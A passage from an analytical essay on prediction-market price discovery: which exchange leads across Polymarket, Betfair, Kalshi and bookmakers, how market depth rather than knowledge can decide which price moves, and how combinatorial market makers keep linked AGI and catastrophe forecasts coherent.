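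The exchanges also led on a simpler count. In 45 episodes, several venues' prices jumped within half an hour of each other. Polymarket jumped first in 49% of them, Betfair in 33%, and the bookmaker BetOnline in 18%. But Aktuğ and Torul's tests show that every venue, including Polymarket and Betfair, adjusted to the others rather than simply holding its price. The evidence of adjustment is much stronger for bookmakers such as BetOnline and William Hill.

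Which of the two exchanges leads depends on how often the researchers sample prices. This comparison includes Everygame, one of the bookmakers missing from the main estimates.

| Interval between prices | Polymarket | Betfair | Everygame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 43% | 28% | 21% |
| 15 minutes | 28% | 42% | 18% |
| 30 minutes | 19% | 48% | 23% |
| 1 hour | 12% | 43% | 38% |

Aktuğ and Torul's explanation for the change of leader doesn't work, because it treats Polymarket as an automated market maker when it had an order book, as Betfair did. They describe Polymarket as reacting instantly but having little depth, and Betfair as reacting more slowly but absorbing larger orders. Gebele and Matthes date Polymarket's switch to an order book to 2022, and Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, describe it using a central order book during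 the 2024 election. Polymarket's price also changed less often than Betfair's, in 1.1% of five-minute intervals against 5.4%. The change of leader may be real, but its cause is unclear.

Everygame's large information share is an error caused by stale quotes. This bookmaker changed its price in only 0.1% of intervals. When a venue posts no new price, the data repeat the old one for up to 30 minutes, so the model records no unexpected changes and then a single large jump when the bookmaker catches up. Variance depends on squared changes, so one rise of ten points adds 100 to the sum of squares, while ten rises of one point add only 10 in total. A bookmaker that copies everyone else late can therefore appear to be a major source of information. In the two weeks around the July assassination attempt on Trump, Everygame changed its price twice and got an information share of 51%.

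Aktuğ and Torul dropped Everygame from their main estimates for this reason. When they repeated the calculation using only periods when Polymarket and Betfair had both moved within the previous two hours, Polymarket's share was still about 40%. However, they also simulated equally informative venues with the real venues' update rates, and those rates alone raised Betfair's measured share by 48 percentage points. They interpret this as a bias toward stale venues, yet Betfair's price changed more often than any other in the simulation. Some of Betfair's share in the real data could come from the same distortion.

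The estimates are also very imprecise. With seven venues in the model, the 90% confidence interval for Polymarket's information share runs from 2% to 84%. Removing William Hill cuts the estimated share from 43% to 8%. A separate test of which venues could be the best left only Polymarket, which is hard to reconcile with such a wide interval. The ranking among the exchanges is therefore unconvincing, but the finding that exchanges lead bookmakers is fairly convincing, because it also appears in the count of jumps and when Aktuğ and Torul average the bookmakers into one price.

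Leadership also changed during the year. From May to July, Betfair and William Hill each had a share of 30 to 45%, and Polymarket had 5 to 10%. By autumn, Polymarket had 30 to 45%. In the month after Kalshi entered, a model with all nine venues gave Polymarket 44%, Kalshi 41% and Betfair 6%. The average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities fell from 7.2 points before Kalshi's entry to 4.2 points after it. Kalshi's rise fits the information view, since Kalshi admitted Americans who could not legally use Betfair or Polymarket, and some of them may have been well informed. But its rise also coincided with the last month of the campaign, and the confidence interval for its share runs from 1% to 42%.

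In the October data, the bookmaker Pinnacle's price held without much sign of informed trading behind it. Pinnacle had a component share of 22%, close to Kalshi's 24%, but an information share of only 3%. Its price moved little toward the others and contributed little new information. This makes it very hard to infer who was better informed from the direction of a correction. A price may hold because well-informed people defend it or because nobody is updating it, and the second is easy to imagine on Metaculus. If a market price moved toward the Metaculus median on an AGI question, the forecasters might have been right all along, or they might not have looked at the question for months.

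### Leaders that change with the subject

*Price Discovery and Trading in Modern Prediction Markets*, by Hunter Ng, Lin Peng, Yubo Tao and Dexin Zhou, compares contracts traded on Polymarket, Kalshi, PredictIt and Robinhood. As Tsang and Yang summarise the results, which exchange's price leads depends on the exchanges' relative liquidity, the price gap between them, and whether large trades lean toward buying or selling. Citing a 2026 version of the paper, Dubach (2026) reports in *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* that Polymarket leads in politics and entertainment, while Kalshi leads in sports and when its trading activity is relatively high.

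The information view predicts the result for large trades, because someone with valuable information wants a large position. The evidence from liquidity is more ambiguous, because informed traders prefer markets where they can trade a lot, but the price in a deep market may also hold simply because moving it takes a lot of money. No exchange is the best informed on every subject, so Polymarket's lead in politics is weak evidence that it would lead on AI.

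Prices can also move together without becoming equal. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices for a Trump victory tracked each other closely in autumn 2024, but Polymarket's averaged 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. An error-correction model can allow for a constant long-run gap like this. One price is then a good guide to changes in the other, but the two remain inconsistent. *Prediction Markets?*, which covers more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the campaign, found less agreement. Prices for identical contracts diverged across exchanges, and daily price changes were weakly correlated or tended to reverse.

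Markets may also lead estimates that nobody can trade. In September 2025, Polymarket introduced contracts on whether companies' earnings would beat analysts' forecasts. Gomez Cram, Guo and colleagues converted the prices into expected earnings and found that they led the analysts' forecasts in price discovery. But the market tended to overreact in the short term, while the analysts underreacted. So when the two differ after news, part of the gap may close because the market price moves back.

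Similarly, in 2024 the Silver Bulletin election model's probability for Trump drifted upward for two weeks and then drifted back, and no market price or competing model moved with it. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* attributes the drift to the model's assumption that Kamala Harris should gain in the polls after her party's convention. Because the cause is known, this is an unusually clear example of market prices holding while another estimate moves away and returns.

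These are the closest parallels to a gap between Kalshi and Metaculus, where only Kalshi has a price. But a company reports its earnings within months, so an analyst who ignores good information soon looks wrong. Forecasters who ignore a market on AGI by 2035 might not look wrong for years.

### Price jumps that fade and price jumps that last

A gap can open because the leading price has moved too far. Tsang and Yang examined 3.65 million trades in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market, focusing on three events whose exact timing they knew. During the June 27 debate between Trump and Joe Biden, the price of YES on Trump rose about 11 cents, but four hours later it was only two cents above where it started. After the July 13 assassination attempt, the price again rose about 11 cents, and the increase lasted.

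Suppose another exchange had left its price unchanged during the debate. At the peak, an observer would have seen an 11-cent gap and might have called the unchanged price stale. Four hours later, the gap would have shrunk by nine cents because Polymarket's price had fallen. The observer can't tell from the first move alone which market is better informed, and has to wait to see which price comes back. Aktuğ and Torul's estimates are rough and come from short periods, but they fit this account. They put Polymarket's information share at 3% around the debate and 24% around the assassination attempt.

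When Biden withdrew from the race on July 21, the price of YES on Trump fell by only about four cents at most and ended the period two cents down. Some of the news was already in the price, because traders had been buying Harris for weeks. Tsang and Yang also found heavy trading in both directions, which suggests that people disagreed about whether the withdrawal helped or hurt Trump. A price can hold after important news even when nobody is certain that it is right.

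Tsang and Yang also estimate how much of the effect of buying and selling lasts. They infer who started each trade by comparing its price with the previous trade's. Dubach checked this method against Polymarket's settlement records for 12 days in 2026 and found a balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for purchases and sales, of 77%. When trades were weighted by volume, the method reversed their average effect on the price five minutes later, showing a fall of 0.37 cents instead of the true rise of 0.69. The reversal disappeared when Dubach left out trades with tied records. The price paths around the three events are firmer evidence because they don't depend on this method.

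### The informed minority

If informed traders hold prices in place, it should be possible to identify them. *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, tries to do this. According to The Jerusalem Post, its data cover 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, 98,906 events and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025.

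A trader can make money by luck, so the researchers compared trades with a benchmark of random trading. LeCompte explains in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the method counts traders as skilled if chance can't explain their gains. Skilled traders made up 3.1% of accounts, and market makers, who post standing offers for others to take, made up another 0.1%. Together, the two groups took more than 30% of the profits.

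Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts generate most of the price discovery. Their trades predict both later prices and final outcomes, and they react to news as soon as it arrives. The other accounts do most of the trading, but they don't make prices more accurate, and they lose money to the 3%.

This is the best direct evidence that informed traders exist and move prices. There may be fewer informed people than informed accounts, since one person can have several. Tsang and Yang found 355 addresses in the presidential market that probably shared an owner with other addresses. The skilled label is also only partly stable. When the researchers tested the skilled traders on separate data, 44% still qualified, compared with the 3% one would expect if the label were meaningless.

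Informed trading also varies by type of contract. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) used 41.6 million Kalshi trades to estimate how far informed orders move prices, and found a greater effect in single-name markets than in broad-based ones. If AI contracts follow the same pattern, a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI would attract more informed trading than one on any company doing so. Some people at OpenAI presumably know whether an announcement is coming, but nobody knows the whole industry's plans that well, let alone whether AGI will cause a catastrophe.

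### What AGI contracts would need

Testing the information view requires frequent trading, because otherwise nobody can tell which price moved first. Many Polymarket contracts are thinly traded. In Dubach's data from February to August 2026, the typical spread during a day had a median of 3.8 cents and was at least 26 cents for a quarter of the observations. If an AGI contract trades only once or twice a week, its last price can be as stale as one of Everygame's, and a late jump would look like new information. Even the Trump contract, which traded around the clock, produced a confidence interval that covered most of the possible range.

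News also has to be relevant to the question being forecast. A debate or a candidate's withdrawal clearly mattered to the election, even when traders disagreed about its effect. AI news often matters to one linked forecast but not to another. If a chief executive hints that the company will soon declare AGI, that matters for Kalshi's announcement contract but hardly for the Metaculus question, which requires a system to pass specified tests. News such as safety test results is relevant to the forecast of catastrophe given AGI, but people could read the same result as a warning or as a sign that the tests work. Trading might then resemble the day of Biden's withdrawal, with many trades and little net change in price.

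Traders must also expect the contract to settle eventually. They needn't hold it until then, because someone who buys at $0.50 can sell at $0.60 if others later agree. But the expected payout gives others a reason to agree, and settled contracts let researchers separate skill from luck. The informed-minority study includes only contracts created after the beginning of January 2023 and resolved by the end of 2025. This excludes contracts on AGI by 2030 or 2035 that were still open, so the study can't show whether anyone is skilled at trading them. Contracts on human extinction have a further problem, because no one would be alive to collect the payout if it happened.

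None of the results described here measures price discovery in AI contracts. The monthly contracts on the best AI model would be the easiest to study, because new rankings are directly relevant to the outcome, the contracts settle within weeks, and both Kalshi and Polymarket list them. A researcher would first have to account for the differences between the two exchanges' terms, perhaps by using only months in which each company had one serious contender.

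## The view that the price that is cheapest to move does the moving

On another view, the price that moves during a correction is the one that takes the least money to move. An arbitrageur who closes a gap between two markets buys as many YES shares in one as NO shares in the other. If one market is much shallower, the same number of shares moves its price much further. Its price then appears to follow the deeper market's, even if nobody in either market knows anything about the event.

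### How depth divides a correction

Suppose two exchanges list the same contract on AGI by 2035, and each uses Hanson's logarithmic market maker. One quotes YES at $0.40 with b = 100, and the other quotes $0.60 with b = 1,000. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because each YES share a trader buys raises the log-odds of the price by 1/b, and each NO share lowers them by 1/b. The log-odds are −0.405 at $0.40 and 0.405 at $0.60.

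The arbitrageur buys x YES shares in the 40-cent market and x NO shares in the 60-cent market, and stops when the prices are equal:

−0.405 + x/100 = 0.405 − x/1,000

The solution is about 74 shares of each, and both markets end at 0.582. The shares cost about $66.30 in total and pay about $73.70 whatever happens. The final log-odds are the average of the two starting values, weighted by b:

L = (b₁L₁ + b₂L₂)/(b₁ + b₂)

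If the exchanges swap depths, the same trade ends at 0.418.

| b in the 40-cent market | b in the 60-cent market | Final price of both | Part of the gap that the 40-cent market closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 58.2 cents | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50.0 cents | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41.8 cents | 9% |

The calculation includes no beliefs about AGI. In an automated market, b depends on how much money a sponsor will risk, so the final forecast depends on which exchange's sponsor will risk more.

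The result extends to any number of market makers. *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets* (2023) shows how to combine several into one. Cotton (2026), in *Non-Convex Market Makers*, notes that their liquidity adds up, so the two exchanges together behave like a single market maker with b = 1,100. Cotton also shows that a fee proportional to the number of shares is equivalent to a spread, so nobody arbitrages a price gap smaller than the fees. If each exchange charged two cents a share, the arbitrageur would stop with the prices at 54.6 and 58.6 cents.

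### The same pattern as with informed traders

In the earlier error-correction example, prices of 60 and 50 cents met at 58, which gave the first exchange a component share of 80%. Two logarithmic market makers with b = 400 and b = 100 that started at those prices would also meet at 58.0 cents. The component share is then the first exchange's share of total depth.

A difference in depth can also produce the lasting and fading surprises in that example. If someone buys YES at random in the deeper market and raises its price by a cent, arbitrage leaves both prices about 0.8 cents higher. If the random purchase is in the shallower market and raises its price by a cent, arbitrage leaves both only about 0.2 cents higher. An economist who saw only the prices might conclude that the deeper market had better information.

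Hasbrouck's information share can also mislead, though slightly less. If random orders of the same size reach both markets, the shallower market's price jumps four times as far, and each market gets a share of 50%. But people often place larger orders where they can trade without moving the price. If orders in the deeper market are four times as large, the jumps are equal and the deeper market's share is 94%, even though no trader has any information. Each price's share of the correction therefore can't show, on its own, whether knowledge or depth was responsible.

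### What depth does to the price of a catastrophe

In the earlier example, AGI traded at $0.50, catastrophe at $0.05 and catastrophe given AGI at $0.20. Suppose a separate logarithmic market maker runs each contract, and an arbitrageur repeats the three-part trade in tiny steps until the prices satisfy the product rule. The final prices depend on which contract is shallow.

| Contract with b = 100 (the others have b = 1,000) | AGI | Catastrophe given AGI | Catastrophe |
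|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 14.7% | 7.1% |
| AGI | 38.9% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Catastrophe given AGI | 49.7% | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 49.7% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

The market's probability of catastrophe ends anywhere from 5.4% to 9.4%, depending only on how the sponsors divided their money. The AGI price barely moves unless its market is shallow, because each set of trades needs only about a fifth of a NO share on AGI. A contract on catastrophe probably attracts less money than one on AGI. If so, much of the movement would be in the catastrophe price, and people might read the rise as news about the danger.

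### Traders who push a price back

Depth determines the result only if nobody trades after the arbitrage. In the two-exchange example, both prices ended at 58.2 cents. A trader who is certain that 40% is right can buy NO in both markets until both prices fall to 40 cents, which takes about 811 shares and costs about $413. The 60-cent price has then moved the whole way to the other, even though its market is ten times as deep. If the trader has only $100, the price stops at about 53 cents. Someone who is certain that 60% is right needs only about $48 to bring the price back to 60 cents, because arbitrage moved it so little. A trader who knows the right price can therefore overcome the effect of depth, but needs more money if that price came from the shallower market.

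Some exchanges limit how much each trader can spend to move a price. PredictIt capped each trader's position at $850 in 2024. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, its price for a Trump victory averaged 53% in the last month of the campaign, compared with 57 to 60% on exchanges without such a cap. The cap may have kept confident traders from buying enough to close the gap, but this is one election, and PredictIt's users may have differed from those on the other exchanges.

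Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) give better evidence in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, which reports an experiment on Manifold, a site with an automated market maker where people trade in play money that they could, at the time, convert into charitable donations. They randomly divided 817 markets, many of them about AI, into three groups. They bought YES in one group until each price rose by five points, bought NO in another until each price fell by five points, and left the third alone. They excluded any market where such a move would have cost more than $2 at the donation rate.

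The bets contained no information, so informed traders had good reason to reverse them, but they did so only partly. The average gap between the raised and lowered prices fell from ten points to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. A smaller follow-up on 110 markets, with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, also found partial reversal.

Prices recovered more where more people were trading. In markets with at least the median number of traders, 33% of the change was reversed within a week, compared with 17% in the others. In markets with more trading in the previous 24 hours, about half was reversed, compared with 19% in the rest. When the same question was also on Metaculus, 47% was reversed, compared with 23% when it was not. Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted this, because people who can look up another estimate have less reason to treat the market price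 as evidence. In their simulations, a random bet has a permanent effect if everyone adopts the new price as their own belief. But only 9% of the markets had a Metaculus counterpart, and the difference between markets with and without one is not quite significant at the 5% level. Neither the number of traders nor the Metaculus listing was randomly assigned, so something else about those questions could explain the faster recovery.

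These results apply well to small AI questions, where a few dollars may move a price and nobody moves it back for months. They apply less to Kalshi's main AGI contracts, which have more money and more traders. Rasooly and Rozzi also left out questions that would settle after 2025, because very long-run markets are less typical of other platforms, though they note that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. This rule would exclude most forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

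### Links that nobody has noticed

A price can also stay the same because nobody is looking at it. Suppose news raises a contract on AGI by 2030 from 40 to 60 cents, while a little-known contract on AGI by 2035 remains at 50. The 2035 price may be very cheap to move, since informed traders aren't defending it, but it stays at 50 until someone notices that the contract with the later deadline now costs less. That trader might then move it most of the way to 60 within a minute. The 2030 contract would appear to lead, even though the people trading it might know nothing special about 2035.

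Cotton treats finding a violation as a cost. If that cost exceeds what the trade would earn, the violation can persist, so a market may offer no profitable arbitrage to ordinary traders but plenty to someone with better software. Market depth also matters, since a ten-cent gap that closes after five shares earns at most 50 cents, too little to justify an hour of work.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* shows how laborious the search can be. It covers Polymarket contracts that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. For markets ending on the day of the American presidential election, a language model checked 46,360 pairs of markets and marked 1,576 as logically dependent. An automatic check reduced these to 374, which the researchers checked by hand. Only 13 pairs met their definition, 11 of them between two markets with several outcomes each. The researchers found none among another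 2,267 pairs on other subjects or dates.

One of the 11 pairs matched a market on the Republican margin of victory with one on which party would control the presidency, Senate and House. *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions*, a forum summary by saguillo2000, Kiffer and colleagues, reports that all 11 pairs had openings for arbitrage and that traders exploited four. The paper itself found no openings in one of the 11, and it mentions five exploited pairs but lists profits for four. Traders earned about $95,000 in total from those four. The openings came mostly when trading was thin, and even the largest were typically worth only about $100.

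By contrast, the study estimates total arbitrage on Polymarket at about $40 million for the year. Around $29 million came from markets where the prices of several outcomes did not add up to $1, and $10.6 million came from mismatched YES and NO prices on a single outcome. Arbitrage between separate markets made up about 0.25% of the total. Traders seem to exploit inconsistencies much more often when the exchange lists the linked prices together.

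The search would have missed the most important links between AI forecasts. It compared only markets with the same end date, which rules out pairs such as AGI by 2030 and AGI by 2035. It also required a set of outcomes in one market to be equivalent to a set in the other. A catastrophe caused by AGI implies AGI, but not the reverse, so that pair would not have counted. The small number of pairs found is therefore weak evidence that linked AI contracts are rare. The language model was also small by current standards, and a search like this is presumably much cheaper now.

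### Getting the money back before settlement

The cost of moving a price includes the time the trader's money is tied up. Polymarket's NegRisk Adapter removes this delay for some trades. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) explain it in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* using an event with three possible outcomes. In a version with companies in place of their letters, exactly one of OpenAI, Google or "another company" will be first to reach some milestone.

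| Winner | NO on OpenAI | NO on Google | Both NOs together | $1 in cash plus YES on another company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Google | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Another company | $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

The last two columns are identical, so two NOs are worth as much as a dollar plus one YES. The adapter lets a trader exchange the NOs for the dollar and the YES at any time. Suppose NO on OpenAI costs $0.55, NO on Google costs $0.65, and someone is offering $0.25 for YES on another company. The trader buys both NOs for $1.20, converts them, keeps the dollar and sells the YES for a profit of five cents. The trader can reuse the money within seconds.

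Polymarket offers no conversion in the opposite direction. If the three YES contracts cost $0.95 in total, a trader can buy all of them, but has to wait until the event settles to collect the dollar.

Gebele and colleagues estimate that traders made $1.086 million from conversions and about $32,000 from complete sets of contracts that they held for settlement. The comparison between the two directions is inexact because nearly half of the $32,000 came from complete sets of NOs, which the traders could have converted. Gebele and colleagues don't know why the traders held these sets instead, though the event may have been about to settle.

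The order books give a cleaner comparison. In sampled hours from April 14 to May 19, 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which the YES contracts were too cheap, which the adapter can't correct, and only 36 in which the NO contracts were too cheap, which it can. In older data from Polymarket's automated market makers, when there was no adapter, the two kinds were about equally common. The periods differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test. Some episodes may also have ended because traders changed their offers, not because of arbitrage. Still, the difference in counts is fairly good evidence that traders correct prices more when they can get their money back quickly.

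Gebele and colleagues also give reason to doubt the $40 million. They found only $291,424 for the same year, because they used much stricter criteria. They counted a conversion only if the trader had bought the NOs within about ten seconds beforehand, and a complete set only if the trader had assembled it within ten minutes. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* grouped purchases made within about an hour. Someone who buys YES at 40 cents and then buys NO at 50 cents after the price of YES has risen has locked in a profit, but risked a loss until the second purchase.

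Gebele and colleagues also left out gaps between YES and NO on a single outcome. Polymarket's order books for the two are mirror images, and in a week of data with 308 million messages they found only 20 mismatches, which looked like errors in the data feed. The $40 million is therefore probably far above what traders earned without risk. Saguillo and colleagues call it an upper bound, and ask which trades corrected mistakes and which happened while prices were catching up with news.

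For AI forecasts, the adapter could help keep prices consistent across a list of companies. It can't help with AGI and a catastrophe caused by AGI, because they aren't alternatives in the same list. A trader who trades on the link between those two has to hold the contracts or find a buyer, and may wait years.

### Order books with little to buy

Sports markets show linked contracts with unequal depth more clearly. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded Polymarket's order books for 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. For each game, one contract pays if a team wins, and others pay if it wins by more than a set number of points. A team can't win by more than five points without winning, just as AGI can't cause a catastrophe unless it exists. If a margin contract costs more than the win contract, a trader can buy YES on the win and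 NO on the margin for less than $1.

Cheng and colleagues found 290 such episodes, nearly all during play and mostly near the end of games. The median episode lasted 16 seconds, but their software checked each book only every four or five seconds and would have missed many shorter ones. In 77% of episodes, a trader could not have spent $100 at the best prices, and the average available size was about 15 shares. A trader who spent at most $100 per episode would have made $560 over the whole month, or less than $2 an episode.

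The contracts on winning averaged $1.4 million in trading each, about 27 times as much as the contracts on margins. If depth decides which price moves, it should usually have been the margin contracts' prices that moved. Cheng and colleagues don't report which price moved, but their data could show this. Basketball is an easy case for arbitrage, because the score is public and contracts settle within hours. Linked AI contracts may be just as shallow without either advantage.

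A set of prices can also look coherent only because the spreads are wide. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* lists eight outcomes for Anthropic's value when the AI company first sells shares to the public. They range from below $1.25 trillion to $2.5 trillion or more, and one covers no sale by the end of 2027. The list covers every possibility if the rules assign each boundary value to one range. The prices below, in cents, come from a copy saved on November 4, 2026. The best offer to buy YES is 100 minus the price of NO.

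| Outcome | Best offer to buy YES | Best offer to sell YES | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.25 trillion | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 5.1 | 7.8 | 6.45 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 62.7 | 68.3 | 65.5 |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 15.0 | 21.0 | 18.0 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 3.2 | 11.1 | 7.15 |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| $2.50 trillion or more | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| No IPO by the end of 2027 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
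| Total | 87.8 | 114.0 | 100.9 |

The midpoints add up to almost exactly 100, but arbitrage doesn't keep them there. Buying YES on every outcome costs $1.14 and pays $1. Buying NO on every outcome costs $7.12 and pays $7. Converting contracts through the NegRisk Adapter isn't profitable either, because every conversion amounts to selling all eight YES contracts for 87.8 cents. Both offers for the leading range could rise by 12 cents with the other seven contracts unchanged, bringing the sum of the midpoints to 112.9, and there would still be no arbitrage. Only the people who post the offers would decide whether the other prices fell.

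Large spreads of this kind are normal for long lists. In *Who Aggregates Information?*, Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026) reconstructed prices for 16,036 Polymarket events with two to ten outcomes. The cost of buying every YES rose with the number of outcomes, and was about eight cents higher for eight outcomes than for two. About 96% of the increase came from the gap between midpoints and selling prices. A forecaster who reads the midpoints as probabilities should allow for several points of slack, especially for long lists.

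### Who supplies the depth

Supporters of the information view can reply that depth in an order book consists of offers people have chosen to make. Someone who offers to sell 10,000 YES shares at 60 cents will probably lose money if the event is 80% likely, so a large offer may be a sign of confidence. On this account, the deep price holds because the people who know most have made offers at that price, and the two views describe the same thing.

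Some of the most skilled traders on Polymarket seem to supply its depth. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, studied 588 million trades there. Successful traders tended to post offers for others to take, while unsuccessful ones tended to take existing offers. The contracts that successful traders acquired through their posted offers tended to pay off.

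But these traders may not be defending a particular price. Three of the study's researchers said in *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) that the top traders act as market makers and react fastest to new information, rather than betting on one side. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that people who post offers in an order book can change or cancel them after news, whereas an automated market maker follows a fixed rule. An order book can therefore be deep on a quiet day and almost empty just after an announcement, and its price can jump without a trade. The arithmetic for two logarithmic market makers doesn't cover this case.

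Zang and colleagues go further and argue that the offers in an order book may keep informed traders away. In their model, a market maker who posts an offer close to the current price loses money when news arrives, because informed traders take the offer before the market maker can change it. Market makers therefore post offers far enough away that news won't move the price to them, and earn money from people who overpay. Informed traders go to an automated market maker instead, if there is one. Some of the supporting evidence comes from a single day of Polymarket's five-minute contracts on the price of Bitcoin, where regular market makers earned 91% of their profit when contracts settled. Those contracts are very different from a ten-year contract on AGI, but the evidence is a reason to doubt that depth always comes from knowledge.

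In automated markets, the link is weaker still, because the sponsor who subsidizes the market can choose b without having any opinion on the question. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that such a subsidy is worthwhile when few people are trading and unnecessary once there are enough traders for an order book. An obscure question about AI catastrophe might need one, and the market's depth would then reflect how much the sponsor wanted a forecast rather than how much anyone knew.

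Price moves caused by large traders are also difficult to interpret. These traders may be well informed, but *Price as Focal Point* (2026) notes that a few rich traders can also move a price without wide agreement. It is hard for an outsider to tell which has happened.

### How to separate depth from knowledge

The best test would vary depth at random. A sponsor could open many pairs of markets on the same AI questions, wait for gaps to appear, and then randomly assign b = 1,000 to one market in each pair and b = 100 to the other. If the prices in a pair were 40 and 60 cents, the depth view implies a final price of 58.2 cents when the 60-cent market is deeper and 41.8 cents when the 40-cent market is. The information view implies the same final price in both cases, because informed traders would undo the effect of depth. If the final prices differed, but by less than the depth view implies,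 the difference would show how much of the effect traders undo.

Random bets on linked contracts would be a useful second test. Rasooly and Rozzi deliberately avoided closely related markets, but an experimenter could raise the AGI price in some pairs and the catastrophe price in others. If traders quickly reverse the rise in the AGI price but not the rise in the catastrophe price, they probably have firmer views about AGI. If the linked price moves instead, someone has noticed the connection and treated the random bet as informative. The experimenter would have to record trades, cancelled offers and the depth of both markets, because an arbitrageur, an informed trader or a market maker changing a quote can all produce the same price path.

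Existing exchanges could supply cheaper evidence. Kalshi has a program that rewards people for providing liquidity, and *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) addresses how to measure the effects when large professional firms start providing it. If a contract's price starts to hold steady during corrections as soon as such a program adds depth, and the same people are trading as before, depth is the more likely explanation. But a deeper market also attracts informed traders, who can then make larger bets. Researchers would therefore need to look at the first hours or days after the change, before many new traders arrive, or follow individual accounts.

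## The view that the market should keep its prices coherent by design

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a market in which gaps between linked prices never open. Explanations based on knowledge or depth start with such a gap, which somebody has to notice and close. In Hanson's design, usually called a combinatorial market, one program keeps a probability for every combination of the listed events and calculates the price of every contract from those probabilities. When someone trades one contract, the program changes all the linked prices at once by a fixed rule.

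### The case against separate markets

Most exchanges rely on traders to keep linked prices coherent. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* compares them to a racetrack, where a bet on a horse to win has no direct effect on its odds of finishing in the top two. Rothschild and Pennock (2014), in *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets*, studied the betting exchanges Betfair and Intrade during the 2012 American presidential campaign. At one point in October, a trader could buy a contract on Mitt Romney for 19.6 cents on Betfair and sell the same contract for 29.8 cents on Intrade. Rothschild and Pennock also found candidates priced above their own parties on a single exchange. When important news arrived and linked prices needed updating, traders often withdrew their offers from the less prominent contracts.

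A joint market on either exchange would have kept each candidate's price below their party's, but it would not have closed the gap between Betfair and Intrade, because prices can be coherent within each exchange and still differ between them.

Rothschild and Pennock object that arbitrage pays people who know nothing about the election for mechanical work that a computer should do. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, likewise want markets to attract traders who bring information instead of computation. The profit can be small, though. In the earlier example, catastrophe traded at 5 cents when the other two prices implied 10. If three separate logarithmic market makers with b = 1,000 ran those contracts, an arbitrageur would earn only about $9 by closing the gap. The more serious problem is that nobody may bother to look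 for a $9 profit, so the published chance of catastrophe could stay wrong.

Separate markets also struggle when few people know anything. If one person has information about an event and everyone else knows that they have none, nobody will bet against that person, but an automated market maker always will. Hanson's *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* adds that a joint market lets a few traders manage a whole set of linked forecasts, whereas simple markets typically need several traders for each forecast.

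A joint market can also require less money up front. Suppose exactly one of four outcomes must happen: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or "another company, or nobody" reaches AGI first. A trader buys a conditional contract on a stock market crash given each outcome, at 20 cents apiece. Separate markets would take 80 cents, even though three of the four conditions must fail and 60 cents will be refunded. A program that tracks the trader's position in every joint outcome can collect only the 20 cents at risk. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar example with nine conditions.

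### One market maker for every outcome

The program starts from a list of outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. For AGI by 2035 (A) and a catastrophe caused by that AGI (C), there are three: both happen, AGI arrives without a catastrophe, or neither happens. The program keeps a running total q_i of the contracts it has sold on each outcome i, and charges each trader the change in a cost function:

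cost(q) = b × ln(exp(q_1/b) + … + exp(q_n/b))

This is the earlier YES/NO formula with n outcomes instead of two. The price of outcome i is again the slope:

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / (exp(q_1/b) + … + exp(q_n/b))

These prices are always positive and add up to $1. The price of an event is the sum of the prices of the outcomes in which it happens. Suppose AGI with a catastrophe costs $0.10, AGI without one costs $0.40, and neither costs $0.50. Then AGI costs $0.10 + $0.40 = $0.50, catastrophe costs $0.10, and catastrophe given AGI costs 0.10/0.50 = $0.20. The program calculates all three from the same outcome prices, so they can't break the product rule.

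If all n outcomes start at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln(n), which is $1,099 for three outcomes with b = 1,000. The maximum loss is higher if the opening prices are unequal. With the same b, if catastrophe opens at 0.10 and traders push its price to nearly 1 before it happens, the sponsor loses about $2,303.

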